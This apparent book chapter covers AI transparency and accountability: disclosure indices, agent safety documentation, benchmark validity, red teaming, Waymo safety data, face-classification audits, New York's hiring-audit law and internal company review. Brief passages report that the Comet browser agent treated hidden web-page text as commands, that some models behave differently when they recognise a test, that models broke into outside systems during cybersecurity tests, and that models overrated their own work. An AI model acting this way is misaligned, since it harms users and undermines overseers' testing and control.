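Large companies disclose information in many places besides model cards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build products on. Its 100 indicators cover the resources behind a model, the model itself and its use after release. A company earns points by making the relevant facts public.

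The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Without that information, buyers can't tell whether a model solved the test questions or had already seen the answers.

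Companies that let anyone download their models do not necessarily describe their training data in full. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the full account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI.

The fall from 58 to about 41 exaggerates how much secrecy grew. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy. They also added four companies with low scores, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, without which the 2025 average would be about 49. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

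Some of the decline is real, though. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven had lower scores the second time and two, IBM and Writer, had higher ones. In 2024, AI21 Labs published figures for the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training. It did not in 2025, and no change in the indicators can explain that omission.

The December 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026. Researchers continue to use its indicators, for example in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclosed about the initial training of 41 language models or groups of models.

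### What the makers of AI agents disclose

Staufer and colleagues gathered public information on 30 prominent AI agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as safeguards, test results and outside testing, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 fields (56%). The share of empty fields was highest for agents that automate office work (66%) and lowest for chat assistants (44%).

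Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Documentation of the underlying model is a poor substitute, because much of an agent's risk comes from its tools, its memory and what it is allowed to do without asking. A model that correctly explains a hotel's cancellation terms could still pay for the wrong room when used as part of an agent.

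Staufer and colleagues found no published safety tests of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, and no sign of outside testing, so a customer may not be able to find out whether it has been tested for safety. Comet works without further approval once it has a task, whereas ChatGPT Agent asks for approval at checkout. In 2025 security researchers discovered that Comet could treat text hidden in a malicious web page as a command.

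An empty field does not prove that a company did no testing, because Staufer and colleagues searched only public documents, in English and Mandarin. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A traveller choosing an agent to book hotels is in much the same position as the researchers, since private tests can't help anyone outside the company compare products.

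### Why a disclosure score is not a safety score

Staufer and colleagues found information in all eight safety fields only for Claude Code. For Manus, a general-purpose agent that tied for last place, they found information in one. Both are among the eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns, so full disclosure does not rule out security problems. This comparison is weak evidence of which agent is safer, because researchers may examine popular products more closely, and a company that publishes a lot may make problems easier to find.

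Most of Wan and colleagues' indicators raise a company's score for disclosing a fact, whether the fact is good or bad. Several cover topics such as water use or the company's organisation chart, which the public may want to know about but which don't affect how often a model makes mistakes.

Suppose an index rates claim-scoring software by how many of ten items its supplier publishes. The supplier of the invented card publishes all ten, including the finding about single parents, and scores 10. A rival's software treats single parents like everyone else, but the rival publishes two items and scores 2. A city that bought by score would choose the software with the known bias.

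A document can also be wrong. Gebru and colleagues state that they do not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains. The supplier could have run its test on unusually easy claims, and the card would show the same 40%. A high score is still useful because it means outsiders have more statements to check.

### The cost of candour

Candid documentation can harm the firm that writes it, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out. For instance, a claimant's lawyer could use the row about single parents as evidence of discrimination. Naming the sources of training data can also be expensive. Wan and colleagues mention a copyright case that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and fear of such cases may help explain why companies disclose so little about their data.

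The index offers indirect evidence about these incentives. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM and the companies in second and third place sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do.

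*MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in the German public sector, describes how poor documentation shifts the burden of assessing risk from the provider to the institution that adopts the model. A city adopting a poorly documented model, for example, would need its own experts to find out what the provider may already know.

Defenders of disclosure reply that nobody can contest a fault they don't know about. On this view, a supplier that loses a contract because its card reveals a bias cannot fairly complain, since the card helped the city avoid a bad purchase. It is unfair when a rival with the same bias wins without disclosing it. The city could prevent this by requiring the same facts from every bidder and treating a blank as a bad answer. Staufer and colleagues similarly suggest that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to set structured requirements.

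Outsiders sometimes discover faults that nobody disclosed. They found them in LAION's images and in Comet because the images were public and anyone could try the browser. But benefit records are confidential, and claimants can't run the city's software themselves. Unless the city or its supplier publishes the results for single parents, a mother who receives her third needless review can't know that the software selects families like hers twice as often.

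## What tests and outside audits show

If a supplier's documents don't show whether its claim-scoring software treats single parents fairly, the city can run the software on old claims and count the results. It can also commission an independent body to audit the system. Both can reveal faults that the supplier left out of its documents or never knew about. But a test covers only the conditions its designers chose, and an audit changes nothing unless someone with power over the system acts on it.

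### From a test score to a claim about a system

Suppose the supplier runs the software on 10,000 old claims, and 40% of the claims it selects contain an error. The city would like to conclude that investigators who use the software next year will also find errors in 40% of the claims they review. That conclusion depends on four assumptions.

One condition is that the test measures what it is named for, which researchers call construct validity. The city knows which old claims were wrong only from past investigators' verdicts. If they overlooked undeclared income, software that also overlooks it will not be marked wrong, and the "accuracy" score will partly measure agreement with those investigators.

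Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, have similar problems. In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) say that researchers have paid too little attention to construct validity (whether a test measures what it is meant to measure), and that two benchmarks for "reasoning" may test it in incompatible ways. Bordes and colleagues propose a 27-question form on matters such as where the test data came from, who or what judged the answers, and whether the data could have leaked into training. Filling it in might remind the city that its old claims are labelled with investigators' verdicts, but it would not make those verdicts any better.

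The city must also assume that good results for the model mean good results for the whole product. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends separate tests for the guardrails that limit what a model may accept or answer, for the code that runs the model, and for the application around it. Results also depend on the people who use the product. If investigators put off high-scoring claims that look laborious, the share of errors they find may differ from the 40% in the test, even though the software selected the same claims.

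The people in the test also have to resemble the people the system will deal with. The supplier's old claims may come from a city with few self-employed claimants, whose incomes vary from month to month. For chatbots, language matters as well. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a workshop abstract, criticises evaluations that use a single language and ignore the setting. Users also make requests the designers never planned for. Zhou describes an assistant that answers questions about clinical research software, and warns that a user might ask it which treatment to choose.

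Finally, the city assumes that nothing important changes after the test. Zhou points out that a product built on another company's model can start to behave differently when that company releases a new version, even if nobody changes the product's code. Engineers can catch some of these changes by rerunning a fixed set of questions after every update. Changes in the world, such as a new benefit rule, are harder to catch without monitoring. Aviation requires incident reports and medicine monitors side effects, but Papakonstantinou and colleagues find no general requirement in the United States for organisations to keep monitoring the AI systems they deploy.

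They also warn that some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

Small doubts about each assumption add up. If the city were 90% sure of each of the four, and the doubts were independent of one another, it could be only about 66% sure of its conclusion:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

A trial with real investigators and new claims would remove much of the doubt about the product and the claimants, but it could not show how the software will perform if a rule changes after the trial ends.

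### A tie on benchmarks and a gap at work

The research group Epoch AI published a current example in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. Epoch also gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on these tasks, and Astra averaged 65%.

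None of the six models met the standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A benchmark question usually has a known answer, so a model can score well without deciding which of its findings matter.

The models also rated their own output above better human work. Developers often use AI models to grade other models' answers because human graders are slow and expensive. If Epoch had used AI graders here, it might have missed much of the shortfall that its staff noticed. Bordes and colleagues consider the choice of judge one of the most important decisions in designing a test.

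Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation, so the 17-point gap may not apply to a benefits office. A city choosing between two products could still use Epoch's method by giving both the same 200 closed files and asking experienced investigators to grade the results.

### Red teaming inside organisations

Red teamers look for failures that an ordinary test would miss. Their tests carry risks of their own. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. How useful the tests are depends on what managers allow the testers to attack and what happens to the findings.

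For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming on generative AI or worked closely with it. Eleven said that red teaming started only after developers had built the software, and four mentioned cases where it started just before release. At that point, a serious finding can delay the launch.

One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team paused the sensors that fed an AI weather forecast. Managers ordered the team to stop the attacks, and the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

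Other red teams worked from checklists. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. A chatbot could pass this test and still give a diabetic dangerous advice. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant on AI safety, because regulators would be unlikely to single it out.

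The testers often had little authority. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Few interviewees drew on research with users, and when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague. Most interviewees had high hopes for automated tools but did not trust the current ones enough to rely on them.

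Some organisations took the work more seriously. A company testing an AI therapy product arranged for a counsellor to see users who showed signs of distress.

Ren and colleagues found their interviewees partly through personal networks, and more than half had less than a year's experience in red teaming. The interviews therefore can't show how common these pressures are, in China or elsewhere. But they show how a company could truthfully say it had red-teamed a product even though its managers had told the testers to be lenient. To judge such a statement, a buyer would need to know when the testing began, what was off limits and which faults the developers fixed.

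Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development and more research with users. Their interviews suggest this might help because early findings are easier to act on, but the researchers did not compare products made with and without it.

### Counting what happened on the road

Driverless taxis are one of the few AI products with extensive evidence about outcomes. Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. It found that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

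This kind of evidence avoids most of the assumptions behind a test score. It covers the whole product on real roads with real passengers, including whatever changes occurred during that time. It also includes a comparison with what people would otherwise use. But the company did the analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the cars hit nothing and injured nobody. If so, the failure added no crashes to the company's figures, although it could have been very dangerous to anyone working on the road.

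An average can also hide a fault that a whole fleet shares. When a person misreads a closure, the fault is limited to one driver, but several of Waymo's cars made the same kind of mistake. The company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

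It may be reasonable for a passenger crossing town to rely on the low average, and for a regulator to treat freeway closures as a separate problem. The city that scores benefit claims would likewise need both an average and a record of unusual failures. It could count needless reviews per 1,000 when the software chooses the files and when clerks do. It would also have to investigate if the software suddenly selected every household in one building, even if the yearly average barely changed.

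### Naming companies in public

Waymo collected its own data, but outsiders can sometimes test a product without the company's help. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same photographs and added two companies.

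| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by about 18 to 30 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for two rivals, Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can tell from this study how much those two had improved, or whether public naming made the other three improve faster.

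Publicity is still a plausible cause of the improvements. The two unnamed companies had error rates close to the named companies' initial rates, as one would expect if the audit had prompted the improvements. However, the named companies might have released better versions anyway. They could also have tuned their software to the audit's photographs, in which case darker-skinned women not in those photographs would have benefited less.

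### New York City's hiring audits

New York City requires bias audits of software that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotion. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an independent auditor must check each tool every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 40% ÷ 50% = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others.

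Few employers have posted audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and had found 44 reports by November 2024, some covering several audits (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

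The main explanation is that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can use the same software and only one may need an audit. When investigators find no audit, they can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, which is the uncertainty *Null Compliance* is named for. The employer may use no such tool, consider its tool exempt, or have put the report where nobody can find it.

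Employers also have financial reasons not to publish audits. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* puts at no more than $547,500 a year. A discrimination case could cost much more, and a published audit might help the plaintiff win. The candid supplier of the claim-scoring software had the same problem.

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided hiring tools altogether. It is hard to say whether applicants gained, because no law makes employers publish the biases of the human recruiters who read the applications instead.

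### What the posted audits contained

The results look better when counted by impact ratio than by audit, since one audit contains many ratios. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 96% of the ratios in the reports collected for *Null Compliance* were above 0.8. In their own larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8.

Missing data make either figure hard to trust. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advanced 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so that the women's impact ratio is 45% ÷ 50% = 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate would lie between these limits:

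90 ÷ (200 + 100) = 30%, if the tool rejected all 100

(90 + 100) ÷ (200 + 100) ≈ 63%, if it advanced all 100

Dividing by the men's 50% gives an impact ratio anywhere from 0.6 to about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

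Some audits had little connection with the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use invented test data if there is too little real data. In one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, which would make the audit very unlikely to detect bias, however the tool treated real people.

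For tools that give scores, the law requires reporting how many people in each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% learns little from this, because two groups can score above the median at the same rate but reach the top 5% at very different rates.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not settle how auditors should gain access to a tool, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

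### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. But applicants seldom know that software rejected them, let alone whether the law covers it. *Null Compliance* reported no known complaints in 2024, and a year later Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The review called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% went to the wrong place.

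The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These are potential breaches because the law lets employers judge whether it covers them, which limits the Comptroller's review too. Still, the difference suggests that the department overlooked problems it could have found.

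The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI Consulting sells these bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. More employers may now post audits, but that would not show whether hiring had become fairer. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, because they don't know who uses the tools or how applicants fared before.

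### What auditors have to work with

Better laws would not solve every problem, because auditors also need data and methods. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 people who carry out AI audits or build tools for them, at companies, universities, government agencies, charities and news organisations. They also classified 390 auditing tools, a broad term that here includes software, checklists and guides. (Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 version with 435.)

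About 190 of the tools help people set or manage standards, and about 120 measure performance. About 45 help auditors discover harms. Around 14 support people who campaign for changes after an audit, and only two help auditors explain their results to a wider audience. These counts don't prove a shortage, since one excellent tool could serve many auditors, but the interviewees said they often had to adapt existing tools or build their own.

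Lack of access to data was one of the auditors' most frequent complaints. One auditor at a civil society group said, "I wish I had something to force people to give me their data." The auditor added that companies mostly let in people willing to praise the technology. Auditors who use a company's official channels often have to disclose their purpose in advance, which gives the company a chance to prepare.

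Some journalists preferred to study systems from the outside, using outputs they collected themselves, for example with programs that imitate users. The audits of face classification worked similarly, since anyone could submit photographs and compare the results.

Auditors also disagree about how to conduct an audit. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 practitioners in which only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit. Two honest, competent auditors could therefore examine the city's software and produce reports that nobody can compare.

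Most of the interviews took place in North America, and the search for tools was in English, so the study may overlook tools used elsewhere.

### Who sees the result and who can act on it

The examples differ most in who learned of a problem and what power those people had.

| Test or audit | Who saw the result | Who could act on it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming of the weather forecast | The team's managers | The same managers | They stopped the attacks |
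| *Gender Shades* | The public and the companies named | The companies, which controlled the software | New versions with fewer errors |
| New York's hiring audits | Anyone who could find them | Mainly employers, and vendors that had no duties under the law | No measured effect on discrimination |
| Waymo's freeway failure | The company and the state | Both | A ban and a nationwide pause |

Public audits seem most promising when the company being audited controls the product and outsiders can repeat the test. In New York, the employer must post the audit of its hiring tool, but a vendor usually built the tool. *Null Compliance* points out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the vendor's training data. Applicants who see a poor result can only apply elsewhere.

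The power to impose fines is of little use to a regulator that can't find violations. New York's department could impose them, but it relied on complaints from people who had no way of knowing they had something to complain about. City & State (2026) reported in August that a separate audit by the Comptroller found the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on its own use of AI. The city still relied on its agencies to report which systems they used.

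California had the information and authority to restrict Waymo's cars on freeways without taking them off city streets, and it didn't have to prove that they were worse than human drivers overall.

A city buying claim-scoring software could get similar powers through its contract. The contract could give an independent auditor access to the data, limit the difference in how often single parents and other claimants face needless reviews, and let the city suspend the software if the difference exceeded that limit. Without such a consequence, even compulsory audits, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, may only record faults.

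The city might still hesitate to suspend software that saves it money. If the audit also went to the tribunal that hears claimants' appeals, a single parent could use the findings without waiting for the city to act.

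## Studies of internal review in companies

A supplier's staff can review claim-scoring software months before outside auditors, who usually see it after a city has bought it. At this earlier stage, changes are cheaper and the software hasn't yet affected any claimants. Since 2019, researchers have asked people in technology companies how such reviews work. Their answers suggest that reviews have become more common and more professional, but that reviewers often lack the time, training or authority to change a product. Almost all of this research records what staff say, so it can't show whether reviewed products treat people better.

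### From intake form to later checks

At the supplier, a review might begin with an intake form, where the product manager describes what the software does, whose data it uses and whom it could harm. A reviewer rates the risk from these answers. Software that affects people's benefits would go to specialists in privacy, law and fairness, while a tool that sorts the supplier's own emails might need only a quick check. The specialists can approve the software, refuse it or set conditions, such as a new test on single parents' claims. A senior manager signs off once the team has met the conditions, and reviewers look at the software again after launch.

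In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a detailed procedure for internal review. They call it an internal audit because employees carry it out, and they divide it into five stages. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google.

| Stage | What the reviewers do | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ask what the product is for and whom it could harm | The product team supplies its requirements and the ethical principles that apply; reviewers write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment |
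| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview engineers and begin listing possible failures | Maps of the people and systems involved, interview findings and a first failure analysis |
| Collecting documents | Check that the records are complete | The reviewers' checklist; the product team's datasheets and model cards |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Test results and a chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
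| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles | A repair plan written with the engineers, a history of design decisions and a summary report |

The failure analysis is a standard tool in aerospace and medical engineering. For the city's software, one entry might be "selects too many correct claims from single parents". Reviewers would estimate how likely and harmful that is, and test the worst risks first.

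Raji and colleagues try the procedure on two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. The reviewers realise that this seemingly harmless product collects data on faces and could exclude people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people. The company could retrain the model on more varied faces, let customers choose whether to use the feature, and then go ahead. The other product screens families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so this review might lead the company to delay or cancel the product.

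The procedure leaves the company to make the hard decisions about which products need a full review and, as in Hong Kong's framework, how large a difference between groups is acceptable. Both products in the paper are invented, so it explains how a review could work but provides no evidence that one has worked.

### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of this research. It covers 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 about people who work on AI in industry. Two of the studies date from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

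In the studies up to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. In later studies, even staff with no formal responsibility for either could explain why they were important. Some of this change may have come from the studies recruiting different people, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also saw a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

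The work has also become more professional. Earlier, companies often tested for fairness because one enthusiast pushed for it or the press had reported a scandal. Since 2023, several studies have found regular testing procedures and specialist jobs, and some employers count good documentation towards staff performance targets.

Training has not kept up. More than 120 of the studies report that even people assigned to this work often lack the expertise for it. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair. Suppose biased software has a 20% chance of looking fair on any one measure. With ten independent measures, the chance that at least one makes it look fair is about 89%:

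1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Real measures overlap, so the chance would be lower, but the supplier could still find a flattering figure if nobody set the measure in advance.

More than 120 studies mention that companies give internal review a lower priority than building and releasing products. Reviewers often have to work to product teams' schedules, which leave time only for superficial tests. Some practitioners fear that their reviews are turning into box-ticking, and some of their colleagues have moved to better-funded work. Startups have even fewer resources to spare for reviews.

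A third complaint, found in more than 100 studies, is that guidelines and tools don't fit daily work. Most fairness toolkits check a finished model's output, although bias may have entered earlier, when someone chose the data or defined the problem. Guidelines can also be too general. The supplier's engineers can't tell from advice to "ensure fairness" whether to compare needless reviews, missed errors or both.

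These counts show how often researchers heard about a problem. They don't show how many companies have it, or how badly.

### What interviews can and can't tell

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants each. Interviews are a good way to learn why a review failed, because a reviewer can describe the meeting in which a manager overruled a finding. But the reviewer may not know what happened to the people who used the product. Employees who agree to talk about ethics are also probably more interested in it than their colleagues are.

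Only two of the studies were controlled experiments, and Deng and colleagues don't identify them. One is probably Boyd's datasheet study, which they cite, but it looked at noticing problems, which is only a small part of a review.

Only nine studies included participants from Asia, so the findings mainly describe companies in the United States and Europe. Most of the research also concerns older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues call for studies of the laboratories that build the most powerful generative models, where the pace and the stakes may change how review works.

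Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine have published studies that met its inclusion criteria, so they have an interest in presenting both the industry and this kind of research favourably. However, their account of understaffed teams and superficial tests is not very flattering to the industry, and they recommend fewer one-off interviews and more long-term observation inside companies.

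### Who can stop a launch

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, used 25 interviews and a survey of 303 people to study how product managers see their role. The managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who uphold standards that senior leaders have set, while engineers and ethics specialists often see them as gatekeepers who decide whether a product is released. The managers could review their own team's work or protect personal data without asking anyone, but they needed backing and incentives from their superiors to commission an audit, run a bias test or delay a launch.

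Smith and colleagues report that committed leaders and company principles made some responsible practices up to fourteen times more likely. They used logistic regression, which normally compares odds, so the increase in percentages may be smaller. For example, if 20% of managers without committed leaders carried out a practice, the odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Fourteen times those odds is 3.5, or about 78% of managers, which is about four times the share. The survey also can't show that leaders caused the difference, because conscientious managers may choose to work for companies with committed leaders.

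A reviewer who reports only to a product manager may be reporting to someone who can't act. Ethics teams have the same difficulty. Stanford HAI's account of interviews by the researcher Ali describes teams that had to win product managers' cooperation one by one, and products that could be released without the ethics team's input.

The problem predates today's chatbots. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) is about the staff responsible for ethics in Silicon Valley companies. Deng and colleagues cite it for cases in which organisations told practitioners to respond to "public calamities", and ideally avoid them, instead of actively looking for bias. An employee with those instructions has little reason to investigate needless benefit reviews, which rarely make the news.

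Some researchers propose review boards with members from several departments and from outside the company. Deng and colleagues report that such boards are rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority or a fixed place in product development. The safety teams that six AI companies have promised the White House will also need authority.

### Incentives and objections

Reviewers also depend on engineers who see the point of their requests. For *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos held a workshop at a startup that makes AI for industrial training and has about ten people in development and related roles. The company's AI management was already certified under ISO/IEC 42001. Jarvers, who was also the company's AI governance officer, derived 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act, and the developers discussed how to meet them.

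The developers saw some requirements as helpful to the product and others as things they already did. They prioritized requirements that served users or made their own work easier, and saw those that mainly help someone else verify the work as box-ticking.

This is only one small company, and its products did not fall under the Act's high-risk rules. But if the attitude is common, engineers will take the least care over the records that outsiders most need. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos suggest explaining how each requirement protects users. An engineer at the claim-scoring supplier might see more point in logging changes to the model if they knew that a tribunal could use the log to work out why a family had been selected.

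Customers can give reviewers more influence. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers showed that they wanted it. Regulation has a similar effect, sometimes before it comes into force, because staff can present a review as a requirement for entering a market. Arguments about long-term profit also persuade managers, but practitioners in many studies said these arguments tend to produce superficial compliance. The city could strengthen the supplier's reviewers by asking to see their findings before it signs the contract.

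People who object to a launch risk their jobs, and several studies in the review describe responsible AI jobs as insecure. Two of Raji's co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led Google's ethical AI team when they helped write the audit procedure. Gebru left in December 2020 in a dispute over a research paper. She says Google fired her, while Google said she resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later, citing breaches of its code of conduct. Some researchers therefore want staff to have a safe way to take concerns outside the company, though Deng and colleagues say it is still unclear how to support this.

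### Stanford's hold on research money

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which examined proposals to one of the university's AI funding programmes. Its reviewers had more leverage than most company staff because researchers received no money until the review was complete.

The new review was meant to cover harm to society. American universities already have boards that protect people who take part in research, but federal rules tell those boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the results, and a project that only analyses existing data may not go before them.

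Applicants wrote a statement, often about a page long, on the risks of their project and how its design would reduce them. The programme chose the proposals it wanted to fund, and at least two academics read each one and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The academics commented anonymously to avoid damaging relations with colleagues. Researchers whose projects raised more concern had to reply before the panel would recommend funding.

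The panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 large and 35 small. It asked for a reply on all the large ones and 10 of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. This could mean the researchers dealt with the risks or that the panel was reluctant to refuse anyone. Rejection was a last resort, and the funding programme kept the final decision.

Two cases show how much the conditions varied. One team planned AI tutors that would learn to keep students engaged. The panel pointed out that the tutors might focus on students likely to stay and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The team promised to test the system with diverse groups and to design it for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an employer could use for surveillance. That team finally committed to explaining the privacy features in its papers, which would do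 little to restrain such an employer.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced their design, and all 23 were willing to go through it again. The share influenced across all 35 projects would be about 38% if none of the 12 who didn't reply had been influenced, and about 72% if all of them had.

In interviews, 4 of 16 researchers could name a specific change they had made, and one of them was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Another six expected to make changes later. Five reported no changes, and the remaining researcher said that the panel's advice could have made a difference if the team had not already collected its data.

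The written record is stronger evidence than these recollections. On 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised a risk that the applicants' statement had not mentioned. The review therefore made the researchers aware of new risks, or at least put in writing risks they had left out.

It is much harder to say whether the projects became safer. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few researchers had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. The evaluation had no comparison group and took place too early to show how the finished systems affected people. A stronger test would give a random half of the low-risk proposals a full review and have independent experts compare all the designs a year later.

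Holding back the money ensured that every applicant took part while most plans could still change. Conference reviewers usually see a project only when it is finished. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted several papers subject to ethical conditions in 2021 and rejected one on ethical grounds. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies look for something similar to withhold, such as permission to hire. The city could withhold the first payment until the supplier has answered questions from the city's reviewers.

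### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accuse some companies of ethics washing, which means using ethics to improve their reputation without letting it constrain their decisions. Smith and colleagues add that no practice is ethics washing in itself, because it depends on whether the company regularly acts on its principles. A bias test, for example, could be ethics washing or not, depending on what the company did when its software failed the test.

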